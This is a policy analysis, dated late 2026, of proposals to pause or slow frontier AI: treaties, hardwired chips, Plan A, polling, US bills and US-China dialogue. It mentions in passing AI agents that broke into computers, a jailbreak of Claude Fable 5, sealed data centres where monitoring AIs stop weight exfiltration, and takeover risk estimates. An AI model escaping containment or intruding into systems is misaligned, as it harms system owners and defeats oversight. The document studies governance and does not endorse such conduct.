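Clusters of more than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would have to move to monitored sites. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has. A commenter on *New Report*, MIRI's announcement of the draft, thought the limit needlessly low, having calculated that such a cluster would need 1,981 years to match the largest training runs of the day. MIRI replied that it is worried about much smaller runs. At the chip speed MIRI prefers for this calculation, 16 chips at half capacity would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about two years.

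The most serious criticism in that discussion came from a defender of Plan A, who said that such agreements often break down in war games and that banning AI research would also slow research on alignment. Another commenter replied that the governing body could approve particular safety experiments as needed. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades if necessary and that leaders could end sooner, but this doesn't address the risk that it breaks down. The draft requires a country to give a year's notice before leaving, during which the others may make sure that it can't pursue superintelligence. However, a government that has decided to race has little reason to cooperate.

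**The hardwired pause** relies on the fact that training a model keeps adjusting its weights, whereas running it only reads them. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can run approved models but are of no practical use for training. Some of these would have one model's weights built in. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by three of the researchers, notes that such chips already exist but sell poorly because models go out of date so quickly. A pause would remove that problem and give chipmakers something to sell while it lasted.

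Models could still become more useful under this plan, because engineers could give them better tools or let them reason for longer without changing the weights. The plan would need controls on existing chips from the first day, because replacing those chips would take years.

Many people doubt that the United States and China would keep to such a deal when each fears falling behind. The three researchers reply that the two countries would be playing a repeated game, in which a government that cheats today loses the benefits of the deal in every later year. If cheating brings a one-off gain $G$, the collapse of the deal costs $L$ a year from the following year, and a government values each year at a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, cheating doesn't pay as long as

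$$G \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,L.$$

A patient government with $\delta = 0.9$ would resist cheating for a gain of up to nine times the yearly loss. With $\delta = 0.5$, it would resist only if the gain were no larger than one year's loss, which is why the researchers list impatient leaders among their caveats. The argument also assumes that the other side would discover the cheating and be able to respond. If a secret project produced an AI that gave its owner lasting dominance, the other side would have no later chance to punish the cheating. The argument is much stronger if cheating on that scale is hard to hide, as the researchers believe it is.

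**Plan A** is closer to pacing than to a stop, at least at first. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a "verified slowdown" that would spread development over perhaps a decade. The United States and China would ban rapid AI self-improvement and raise a shared ceiling on capability. Developers would publish their research methods, which would help others catch up. In the mid-2030s everyone would pause once AI was about as able as the best human experts, and use those AIs to work out how to align a superintelligence. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

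The plan also includes a safeguard in case the deal collapses. Computing power would keep growing during the deal, so the race would then restart faster than before. Each side would therefore be able to destroy the other's new data centres, either through remote switches or because the centres were in third countries.

People who prefer a complete halt object that an AI capable of solving alignment may already be too dangerous to use. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, answers that the AIs would work in sealed data centres, watched by AIs from other companies and countries. The data centres' connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause would continue. The break-ins of 2026 give reason to doubt that the seals would hold. Kokotajlo accepts much of the halt supporters' objection.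 In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopt the plan.

Astral Codex Ten also gives three reasons why Plan A doesn't wait longer. Arms control agreements tend to fall apart, a hidden stock of perhaps 1.5 percent of the world's AI chips could become dangerous after more than a decade, and better algorithms would eventually put dangerous training within reach of a university. These reasons apply to MIRI's plan too, although its limits on research are meant to slow progress in algorithms.

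The people behind these proposals agree that political will is missing. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who helped write the chip proposal, told Nautilus that political will may be the hardest part, but that crippling cyberattacks could change what policymakers consider reasonable. MIRI likewise argues that policies often lack support until a crisis or a surge of public feeling. Plan A estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that it, or something like it, will happen. That estimate has no 2028 deadline, and in the paper's scenario the president elected in November 2028 makes the deal, so the chance by the end of 2028 must be lower.

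### Slow, pause or ban

Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults in April and May 2025 to choose between two priorities for the government. Eighty percent chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent chose developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules.

FLI polled 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI in the autumn of 2025. Greg Colbourn quotes the results in a comment on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development, while 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Because the 64 percent includes both people who would wait for proof and people who would never allow it, it shows support for FLI's conditional ban, not for a permanent one. FLI published the poll to support its campaign,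 which is a reason to prefer Gallup's figures where the two overlap.

Polls on a pause are older. In April 2023 YouGov told Americans that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69 percent supported it. Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked about a pause that spring with different wording and found 51 percent in favour and 25 percent against. The Sentience Institute, another research group, found in 2023 that 63 percent would ban AI smarter than humans.

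The wording of a poll question evidently affects support about as much as the severity of the policy. Support falls from 80 percent for rules that slow AI to 63 or 64 percent for some kind of ban, but the two polls on a pause differ by 18 points. The polls consistently show that only a small minority of Americans want AI to go faster.

All these answers came before the attack on Hugging Face, which may have increased support. Respondents also lost nothing by backing a pause. *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that after Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Nvidia's shares fell 3 percent and Intel's 6 percent on the next trading day. People would be less willing to support a pause that shrank their retirement savings than a hypothetical one in a questionnaire.

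As of 2025, few people voted on the basis of AI. When Gallup asked Americans that year to name the country's most important problem, technology of any kind drew about 1 percent of answers or fewer. A legislator who ignored the 80 percent who wanted safety rules would therefore have lost few votes. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AI could be the biggest issue of the 2028 presidential election because the companies will be so large by then. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* doubted that this would help Plan A, because voters angry at AI companies might prefer a candidate who promised to nationalise them, which is a simpler idea than a treaty with China.

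### Money and marches

Most of the campaign money has gone into a fight over rules much milder than a stop. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by Greg Brockman of OpenAI, raised about $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 midterms. It opposes strict state regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million, about a sixth as much, to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more regulation but was not asking for a stop.

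Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, as its first target. Bores had sponsored a state law that makes developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't limit how fast they may train new models. If the industry's donors will spend heavily against a law like that, they would presumably spend more against a ban.

Campaigners for a stop have little money and rely on a small number of volunteers. PauseAI, a protest movement founded in 2023, brought about 60 people to Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. Their main demand wasn't a stop; they accused the company of breaking a promise about safety testing. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis to promise to stop releasing frontier models if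 the other companies did too, but ended his strike without getting that promise.

Campaigners have had more success with lobbying than with marches. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a call by the campaign group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Signing commits a politician to little, but it tells campaigners whom to approach when a bill comes up. PauseAI also tries to show that a stop is practical. Its *Building the Pause Button* points out that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed for the best AI chips, and that these machines already have remote kill switches.

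### Whether campaigners have changed a decision

The best candidate is a rule that Anthropic adopted in November 2026. In early August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested barring companies from using a model for AI research until some months, perhaps nine, after it finished training. Less than four months later, Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, and Amodei asked Congress to require a longer one. The two rules work the same way, though Anthropic's wait is about a twentieth as long. Anthropic's staff could easily have thought of the idea themselves, and no public document shows that they took it from AI Futures Project.

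The case that campaigners influenced the other delays of 2026 is weaker. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, and its executives and Anthropic's were worried about AI long before anyone protested outside their offices. Campaigners may have helped to create that worry over many years, but their influence can't be separated from the effect of what the executives saw in their own models. Kokotajlo was encouraged that more than 1,000 employees asked for the means to slow AI within weeks of Plan A's publication. But the employees' statement asks for far less than Plan A, and its timing is weak evidence that Plan A influenced it.

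### Does asking for a stop hurt milder limits?

Demanding a ban could make a modest law look reasonable, or it could let opponents dismiss every limit as an attempt to shut AI down. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the first possibility in experiments published in 2022, and found that a radical group could increase support for moderates in the same movement. The effect came from radical tactics rather than a radical agenda. If the same holds for AI, calling for a ban does little by itself to help people who want a waiting period. The experiments concerned climate change and animal rights, so they are only a rough guide to AI.

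There are signs of the second effect. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, yet the Los Angeles Times covered his essay as "talk of AI pause" and reported that other executives had called for "some sort of pause". Trump responded by alleging a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which grouped opponents of a local data centre with the head of Anthropic. But he was reacting to Amodei's moderate proposal, and he might have been no friendlier to it if campaigners for a ban had stayed silent.

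The two camps also want many of the same first steps. To reach the agreement MIRI proposes, both countries would first track chips and share limited information, then set up secure channels between officials and give notice of major training runs. A supporter of MIRI's plan argued in a comment on *New Report* that a complete halt is only two or three steps beyond Plan A, so campaigners needn't choose between them yet. They would have to choose, though, if Congress offered a weak law in exchange for their dropping the issue.

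The AI Futures Project has tried hardest to bridge the gap. Its August proposals start with a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers. A milder rule would reserve 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Regulators wouldn't need to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used that share to improve its models would have to publish the results, and its rivals could use them.

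Even this milder programme is far from ordinary safety law. The group's preferred rule is a legal limit on risk, and its example allows each company a 1 percent chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. If three companies ran that risk for 17 months, the total chance would be about 40 percent. The group calls the monthly limit enormously high, but in the same example the chance of a takeover is 75 percent if AI development goes ahead at full speed.

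Kokotajlo may now regret that almost nothing important happens in Plan A until the deal with China. He thinks American rules would be easier to get than the deal, and that China would be more likely to agree once the United States had begun to restrain its own companies.

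## Will governments slow AI development by law?

Governments will probably pass more laws on frontier AI by the end of 2028, but most of them won't slow its development. The laws that pass most easily require companies to publish information and hire auditors, which they can do without delaying a training run. As of December 2026, no US statute clearly lets an official stop a training run. But in June a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to suspend a finished model, Claude Fable 5, for 18 days, and one bill in Congress would give officials similar power over training.

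### What the laws can do

Disclosure laws let outsiders see what an AI company is doing but don't change its schedule. Blocking a release reduces the company's sales, but a government can directly delay the next model only by restricting training. Limits on data centres act more slowly, by reducing the number of chips that companies can run.

| Strongest effect | Measure | Status in December 2026 |
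|---|---|---|
| Disclosure or audit | California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| Disclosure or audit | New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Disclosure or audit | Illinois's frontier AI law | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 |
| Disclosure or audit | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed in September 2026; voluntary |
| Blocking a release | EU AI Act | Enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 |
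| Blocking a release | US export controls | In force; used against Anthropic in June 2026 |
| Blocking a release | Senate draft by Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz | Draft |
| Blocking training | FRONTIER Act | In a House committee; one sponsor is rewriting it |
| Blocking training | National AI Charter Act | Outline |
| Blocking training | Sanders and Casar's superintelligence ban | Announced in September 2026 |
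| Limiting data centres | Local bans and restrictions | Approved by voters in at least 38 places |
| Limiting data centres | Pause on new projects in Texas | Promised by the governor-elect |

All three state laws written for frontier models require only disclosure and, in Illinois, a yearly independent audit. California requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and New York's law is similar, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

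California's law could slow development in one indirect way. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so the state could fine a company that promised in its framework to stop training at some level of danger and then continued. But the company writes the framework and can remove that promise, much as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

Two state legislatures have tried to go further. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to meet safety requirements before training a model and to be able to shut it down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature then passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition.

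The states may try again soon. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won six more governorships in the November 2026 elections, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Some Republicans are interested too. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to bring back a bill on safety protocols and incident reports, which again would not limit training.

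### The attempt to override state laws

The federal government has put more effort into stopping state AI rules than into writing its own. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department.

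A bill drafted in June 2026 could have prevented states from slowing AI development. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed to override for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This would have voided any state law that delayed training, since such a law regulates development. Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

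In November Trahan proposed a federal minimum instead, which would leave stricter state laws in force. If her proposal passes, California could still add a waiting period. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, so the state has some power over them, but the companies would probably argue in court that California can't regulate training in another state's data centres.

### Europe's power over the market

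Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion.

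This power doesn't apply to a training run in Texas. The act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and a company that expected trouble with regulators could choose not to sell the model in Europe and still use it in America to build a successor. The Commission does get some warning, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed $10^{25}$ operations.

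Europe's influence over training therefore comes from its control over access to its market. A company might postpone a training run to build better safeguards if it expected the Commission to keep an unsafe model off the market. But this influence weakens as AI becomes more useful for AI research, because developers gain more from models they never sell.

### Data centres

Voters approved bans or restrictions on data centres in at least 38 jurisdictions on 3 November, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). The movement is less widespread than this total suggests. Twenty-one of the successful measures were in Ohio, and some of them only require extra approval or change zoning rules, as the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out.

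Texas could matter more, because so many companies are building there. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, called for a pause on new projects until the state adopts tougher rules (Mint's *US midterms 2026*). The simplest way to impose one would be to stop approving new grid connections. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, already tightened the rules for connecting very large users and lets the grid operator cut their power in an emergency. The operator may therefore be able to interrupt a training run during a heatwave, which no AI regulator in the country clearly has the authority to do.

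Hinojosa takes office in January. The Texas legislature meets in regular session only in odd-numbered years, so it would have to pass a pause in the first half of 2027 or wait for her to call a special session.

Even a strict pause on data centre approvals would have little effect on frontier training by the end of 2028. If a data centre takes two years to build, stopping approvals in spring 2027 reduces capacity only from spring 2029, unless the pause also covers centres already under construction. Companies can also build elsewhere. If a state has a fifth of the country's planned capacity and two-thirds of the blocked projects move to other states, the country loses about 7 percent of its planned growth. Developers would probably protect their largest training runs and let customers bear the shortage. After the election, analysts still expected strong spending on AI in 2027, according to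 *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a national ban on new data centres, which would be much harder to escape than a state or local one, although companies could still build abroad. Many residents object to data centres because of electricity bills and water use, so if their objections slowed AI development by leaving developers short of chips, the slowdown wouldn't count as deliberate restraint.

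### Who suspended Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US order to block all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers instead of trying to sort them by nationality.

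The Commerce Department issued the order under its authority over exports. Export controls usually keep technology from leaving the country, but they can also apply when someone in the United States shares controlled technology with a foreign citizen, known as a deemed export. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

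Amazon had told the government it had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find the same ones. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The department let selected partners use Mythos 5 from 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his staff had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which sounds very much like licensing, although Congress had never passed a licensing law.

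The suspension is a precedent for state-imposed delay because an administration that opposed slowing AI still stopped a model within hours when it saw a security threat. The legal risk was fairly low, since the 2018 export control statute exempts such decisions from most of the usual court review of agency decisions. That month, the White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Gold calls this a request, while *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5* calls it a directive.

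But the order restricted the use of two finished models and left Anthropic free to train others. A similar order could hamper training by denying foreign staff access to an unreleased model, especially at companies that employ many foreign researchers. American staff could continue the work, though, so it would be a poor way to stop a training run.

The way the suspension ended also suggests that export controls suit delays of weeks better than delays of a year. Anthropic said the order didn't explain the government's concern in detail, so the company had no published standard to meet, and the two sides settled the matter by negotiation. Opposition would have grown the longer the freeze lasted, because investors were already complaining that it gave Chinese developers time to catch up, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*.

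### Trump and the White House Accord

Trump opposes slowing AI. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's first essay, he called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and wrote that strong regulation would drive the companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy" (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)).

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not enforceable in court. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, and he evidently saw no contradiction, because a company can comply with the accord without slowing its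 training. The accord may still make a law on audits easier to pass, since the president and the companies have already accepted the principle.

### The bill that could stop a training run

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. Most of it concerns disclosure and audits. The largest developers, for instance, would have to hire a licensed verification organisation and give it access to unredacted records. But Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

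The secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, about as long as Anthropic's pretraining delay. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing and then go to court. An order would also cover any later model trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so the developer couldn't avoid the order by training a near copy.

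The fine for disobeying would be up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Anthropic took in that much roughly every two hours in the first nine months of 2026. But wilful violations would also be crimes, and executives would probably fear prosecution more than the fine.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a model evading control, or a crime such as a cyberattack committed without meaningful human oversight. After the attack on Hugging Face, a secretary could have argued that OpenAI's training runs posed such a risk, but could also have done nothing, because the bill permits an order without requiring one.

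A model would probably not qualify just because its abilities had advanced faster than safety research. Section 8 is therefore much narrower than the limit Amodei wants, which would apply before a catastrophe was imminent. *Congress moves at tech pace* similarly objects that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events.

The wording may also exempt the early part of a training run. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than $10^{26}$ operations, so a company could argue that a half-trained model below that threshold isn't a frontier model yet. That would matter because runs are much easier to postpone before they start.

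The act could even reduce the government's current powers, because Section 8 would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who wanted to repeat the Fable 5 order on those grounds would have to follow the new procedure, but they might not have to if they cited another threat to national security.

Trahan's November revisions would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. The revisions could come closer to Amodei's proposal if "correct" includes stopping a run until the safeguards are ready, but she hadn't published the full text by the end of the month. They would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

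Other proposals range from mild to very severe:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers maintain a way to shut their systems down.
- The Senate draft would create a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, while overriding state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to hold a federal charter, renewable every ten years, and let inspectors order emergency shutdowns.
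- Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development temporarily.

None of their sponsors has described a waiting period like Amodei's.

### What the new Congress can do, and by when

The FRONTIER Act will almost certainly have to be reintroduced, because any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 expires. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A House committee approved eleven related bills in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

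Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans even if they all voted together. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

Democrats can investigate without Republican help. Their House committee leaders have asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. The companies can decline for now, but from January the committees can issue subpoenas. They could demand dated training schedules, which would show whether a delay like Anthropic's was real.

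A law also takes time to have any effect. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write the main rules and gives large developers a year before they must publish safety frameworks and commission audits. Those duties would begin in mid-2028 if Trump signed the act on 30 June 2027, and in 2029 if he signed it in 2028. If "by 2028" means before 1 January 2028, they would almost certainly begin too late to count.

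The emergency power apparently wouldn't have to wait for the new rules. Even if Congress passed it in the autumn of 2028, the secretary could still stop a training run that year.

Supporters could attach AI rules to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, usually in December. The December 2027 bill is probably the last convenient one for any rule that has a one-year delay and must take effect by the end of 2028.

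Congress can move much faster when it wants to. In 2024 it passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, and the bill was signed less than two months after it was introduced. But Trump repeatedly postponed enforcing it. A law that slows AI would face the same problem if the president disliked it.

### Why a law may come

The companies that would have to obey a new law are asking for one. The journalist Rebecca Kern told Broadband Breakfast that a federal bill modelled on the New York and Illinois laws would meet less resistance from the industry because Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape those laws. The incidents of 2026 also gave legislators specific problems to fix. After the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for rules on containing AI agents (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

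The elections then showed that politicians could safely oppose AI companies. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. According to the journalist Casey Newton, as relayed by Newsroom America, Elon Musk spent nearly half a billion dollars on the elections, and he and pro-AI political funds got almost nothing for their money. Republicans who want to win in 2028 may decide to oppose the companies too. Shakeel Hashim of the newsletter Transformer predicts that a bill on frontier models will pass in early 2027 and thinks Trump might sign it.

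This is a good argument for expecting an audit law, but much weaker evidence for a law that delays training. Representative Sam Liccardo listed disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing as ideas that both large developers and safety advocates already support. Those measures are the easiest to pass because they take little of the companies' time.

### Why it may not

Opponents only need to delay a bill until the 2028 presidential campaign takes up Congress's attention. In the Senate, 41 of the 44 Republicans would be enough to block it. Democrats also disagree about what a bill should do. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, favours national standards and audits before release, while Jayapal wants charters and Trahan also wants developers to be liable for harm. Some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special AI committee because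 it would take work away from their own committees.

Newton compares the present moment with 2016, after which Congress spent years discussing social media without passing meaningful regulation. The comparison is worrying, but the chief executives of Facebook and its rivals never publicly asked for limits on how fast their companies could develop new technology, as some AI chief executives have.

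Rivalry with China is probably a greater obstacle. Any senator who votes to delay AI training in the US will be accused of helping China, and that accusation is hard to answer unless China also commits to slowing down. The accusation is much weaker against a senator who votes to require audits. The industry will also keep lobbying in Washington, whatever its election spending achieved in November.

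If Congress passed a version of the FRONTIER Act, the law would count as a binding national limit from the day Trump signed it. But the commerce secretary would decide whether to use it, and would work for Trump until January 2029. The power is therefore considerably more likely to exist by the end of 2028 than to delay a training run by then. An attack that frightened this administration could quickly persuade it to use the power.

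## Would the United States and China agree to slow down, and could each check the other?

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of dangerous incidents, but neither has proposed limiting its own training. A working channel for those warnings is a realistic goal for 2028. An agreement to slow down is much less likely, because both governments treat AI as a race they must not lose, and neither can reliably check what the other's data centres are computing.

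### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a modest aim, a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Officials discussed AI again during trade consultations in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes those exchanges as candid and constructive.

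Xi visited Washington later that month. The two leaders announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It is unclear whether that meeting took place.

In the American account, the leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel but said only that it respects the American wording, Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the Super Intelligence Dialogue is not a negotiation about the superintelligence that campaigners want to ban.

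According to InfoCom, the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would qualify or what information each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both countries would first need rules making their own companies report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. He thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

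Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks these results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow at present. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A new tariff fight could also easily disrupt the AI talks, because Bessent handles both trade and AI, and the trade truce now runs only until about 10 January 2027.

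### How China responded to Amodei

Two weeks before the summit, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook". It accused him of trying to contain Chinese AI with technological barriers and regulatory monopolies, according to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026). *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry joined the criticism. CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”* reports that Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, linked Amodei's position to competition from cheap Chinese models.

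Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, attributes the "playbook" remark to Xi, but the other reports attribute it to the newspaper. The difference matters because a hostile editorial leaves room for negotiation, and Xi did agree to the dialogue within two weeks.

Most of this criticism concerned American motives, and a proposal without chip restrictions would have been harder to dismiss on those grounds. But the foreign ministry also objected to "fear-mongering", so dropping the restrictions might not have been enough. Trump's response was no more encouraging. He said "Whoever wins AI wins" the day after the essay appeared.

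### Asking for cooperation while withholding chips

Amodei ranks possible agreements with China on four levels, as Aditya Sinha, a public policy professional, explains in The New Indian Express. The first is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, the third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the fourth is a full pause. The weapons ban would be the easiest to negotiate, since neither government wants AI to help terrorists build such weapons and Bessent had already raised the danger from non-state actors. But it wouldn't restrict frontier training.

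In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. He also wants action against smuggling and against Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants to stop unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. In his November essay, he again asked Washington to coordinate with China on safety and to keep the export controls.

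He combines them because he thinks a larger lead would give American companies more time to be careful. In January he wrote that chip restrictions would give democracies a "buffer", according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026). He also thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic made a similar case to the Senate in December 2025, when its head of national security policy, Chhabra (2025), called access to chips the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up. The company would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors.

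Chip controls don't rule out every agreement. In 2024, two years after the United States imposed sweeping restrictions on chip sales, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But that agreement didn't set China back in the AI race. Under a joint limit on frontier training, China would have to accept second place while the United States kept withholding the chips China needs to take the lead. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May that the governments discuss chips in separate meetings, which might make the talks less tense, but China would still be giving up just as much.

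American negotiators could offer to relax some export controls in return for inspections. Amodei wants to keep the controls in place, which would leave negotiators with less to offer.

### How much time the American lead can buy

China's best models are probably five months to a year behind America's. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, according to Freedom Bunker. Kimi K3 was about five months behind the trend in Epoch AI's data. Neither figure includes unreleased American models, so the real gap could be larger.

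The United States leads China by much more in computing power than in AI capability. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing capacity at about ten times China's and growing. Chinese developers stay closer in capability partly because they can learn from American methods and distil American models.

A lead lets the United States slow down alone for a while. Suppose it is $g$ months ahead, slows to a fraction $a$ of its normal pace, and China advances at a fraction $b$ of that same pace. China catches up after

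$$T=\frac{g}{b-a}$$

months. With a six-month lead and China moving at full speed ($b=1$), a complete American halt could last six months and half speed could last twelve. Either way, the United States ends up six months behind where it would have been. If China doesn't slow down, the time gained can never exceed the lead, however gently the United States spends it.

China's pace therefore matters as much as the size of the lead. At $b=0.75$, the United States could go at half speed for 24 months and gain the extra year Amodei hopes for. Tighter chip controls might reduce $b$. An American slowdown might reduce it too, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to distil. But if AI starts to speed up research in China as it has at Anthropic, $b$ could rise, and at $b=1.25$ the United States could go at half speed for only eight months.

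These figures assume that Washington would tolerate a shrinking lead until it reached zero, but political pressure would probably end the slowdown earlier. The argument that safety rules wouldn't make the United States lose the race is convincing for rules that delay development by a few weeks, but much weaker for a year's delay.

### When racing stops being worthwhile

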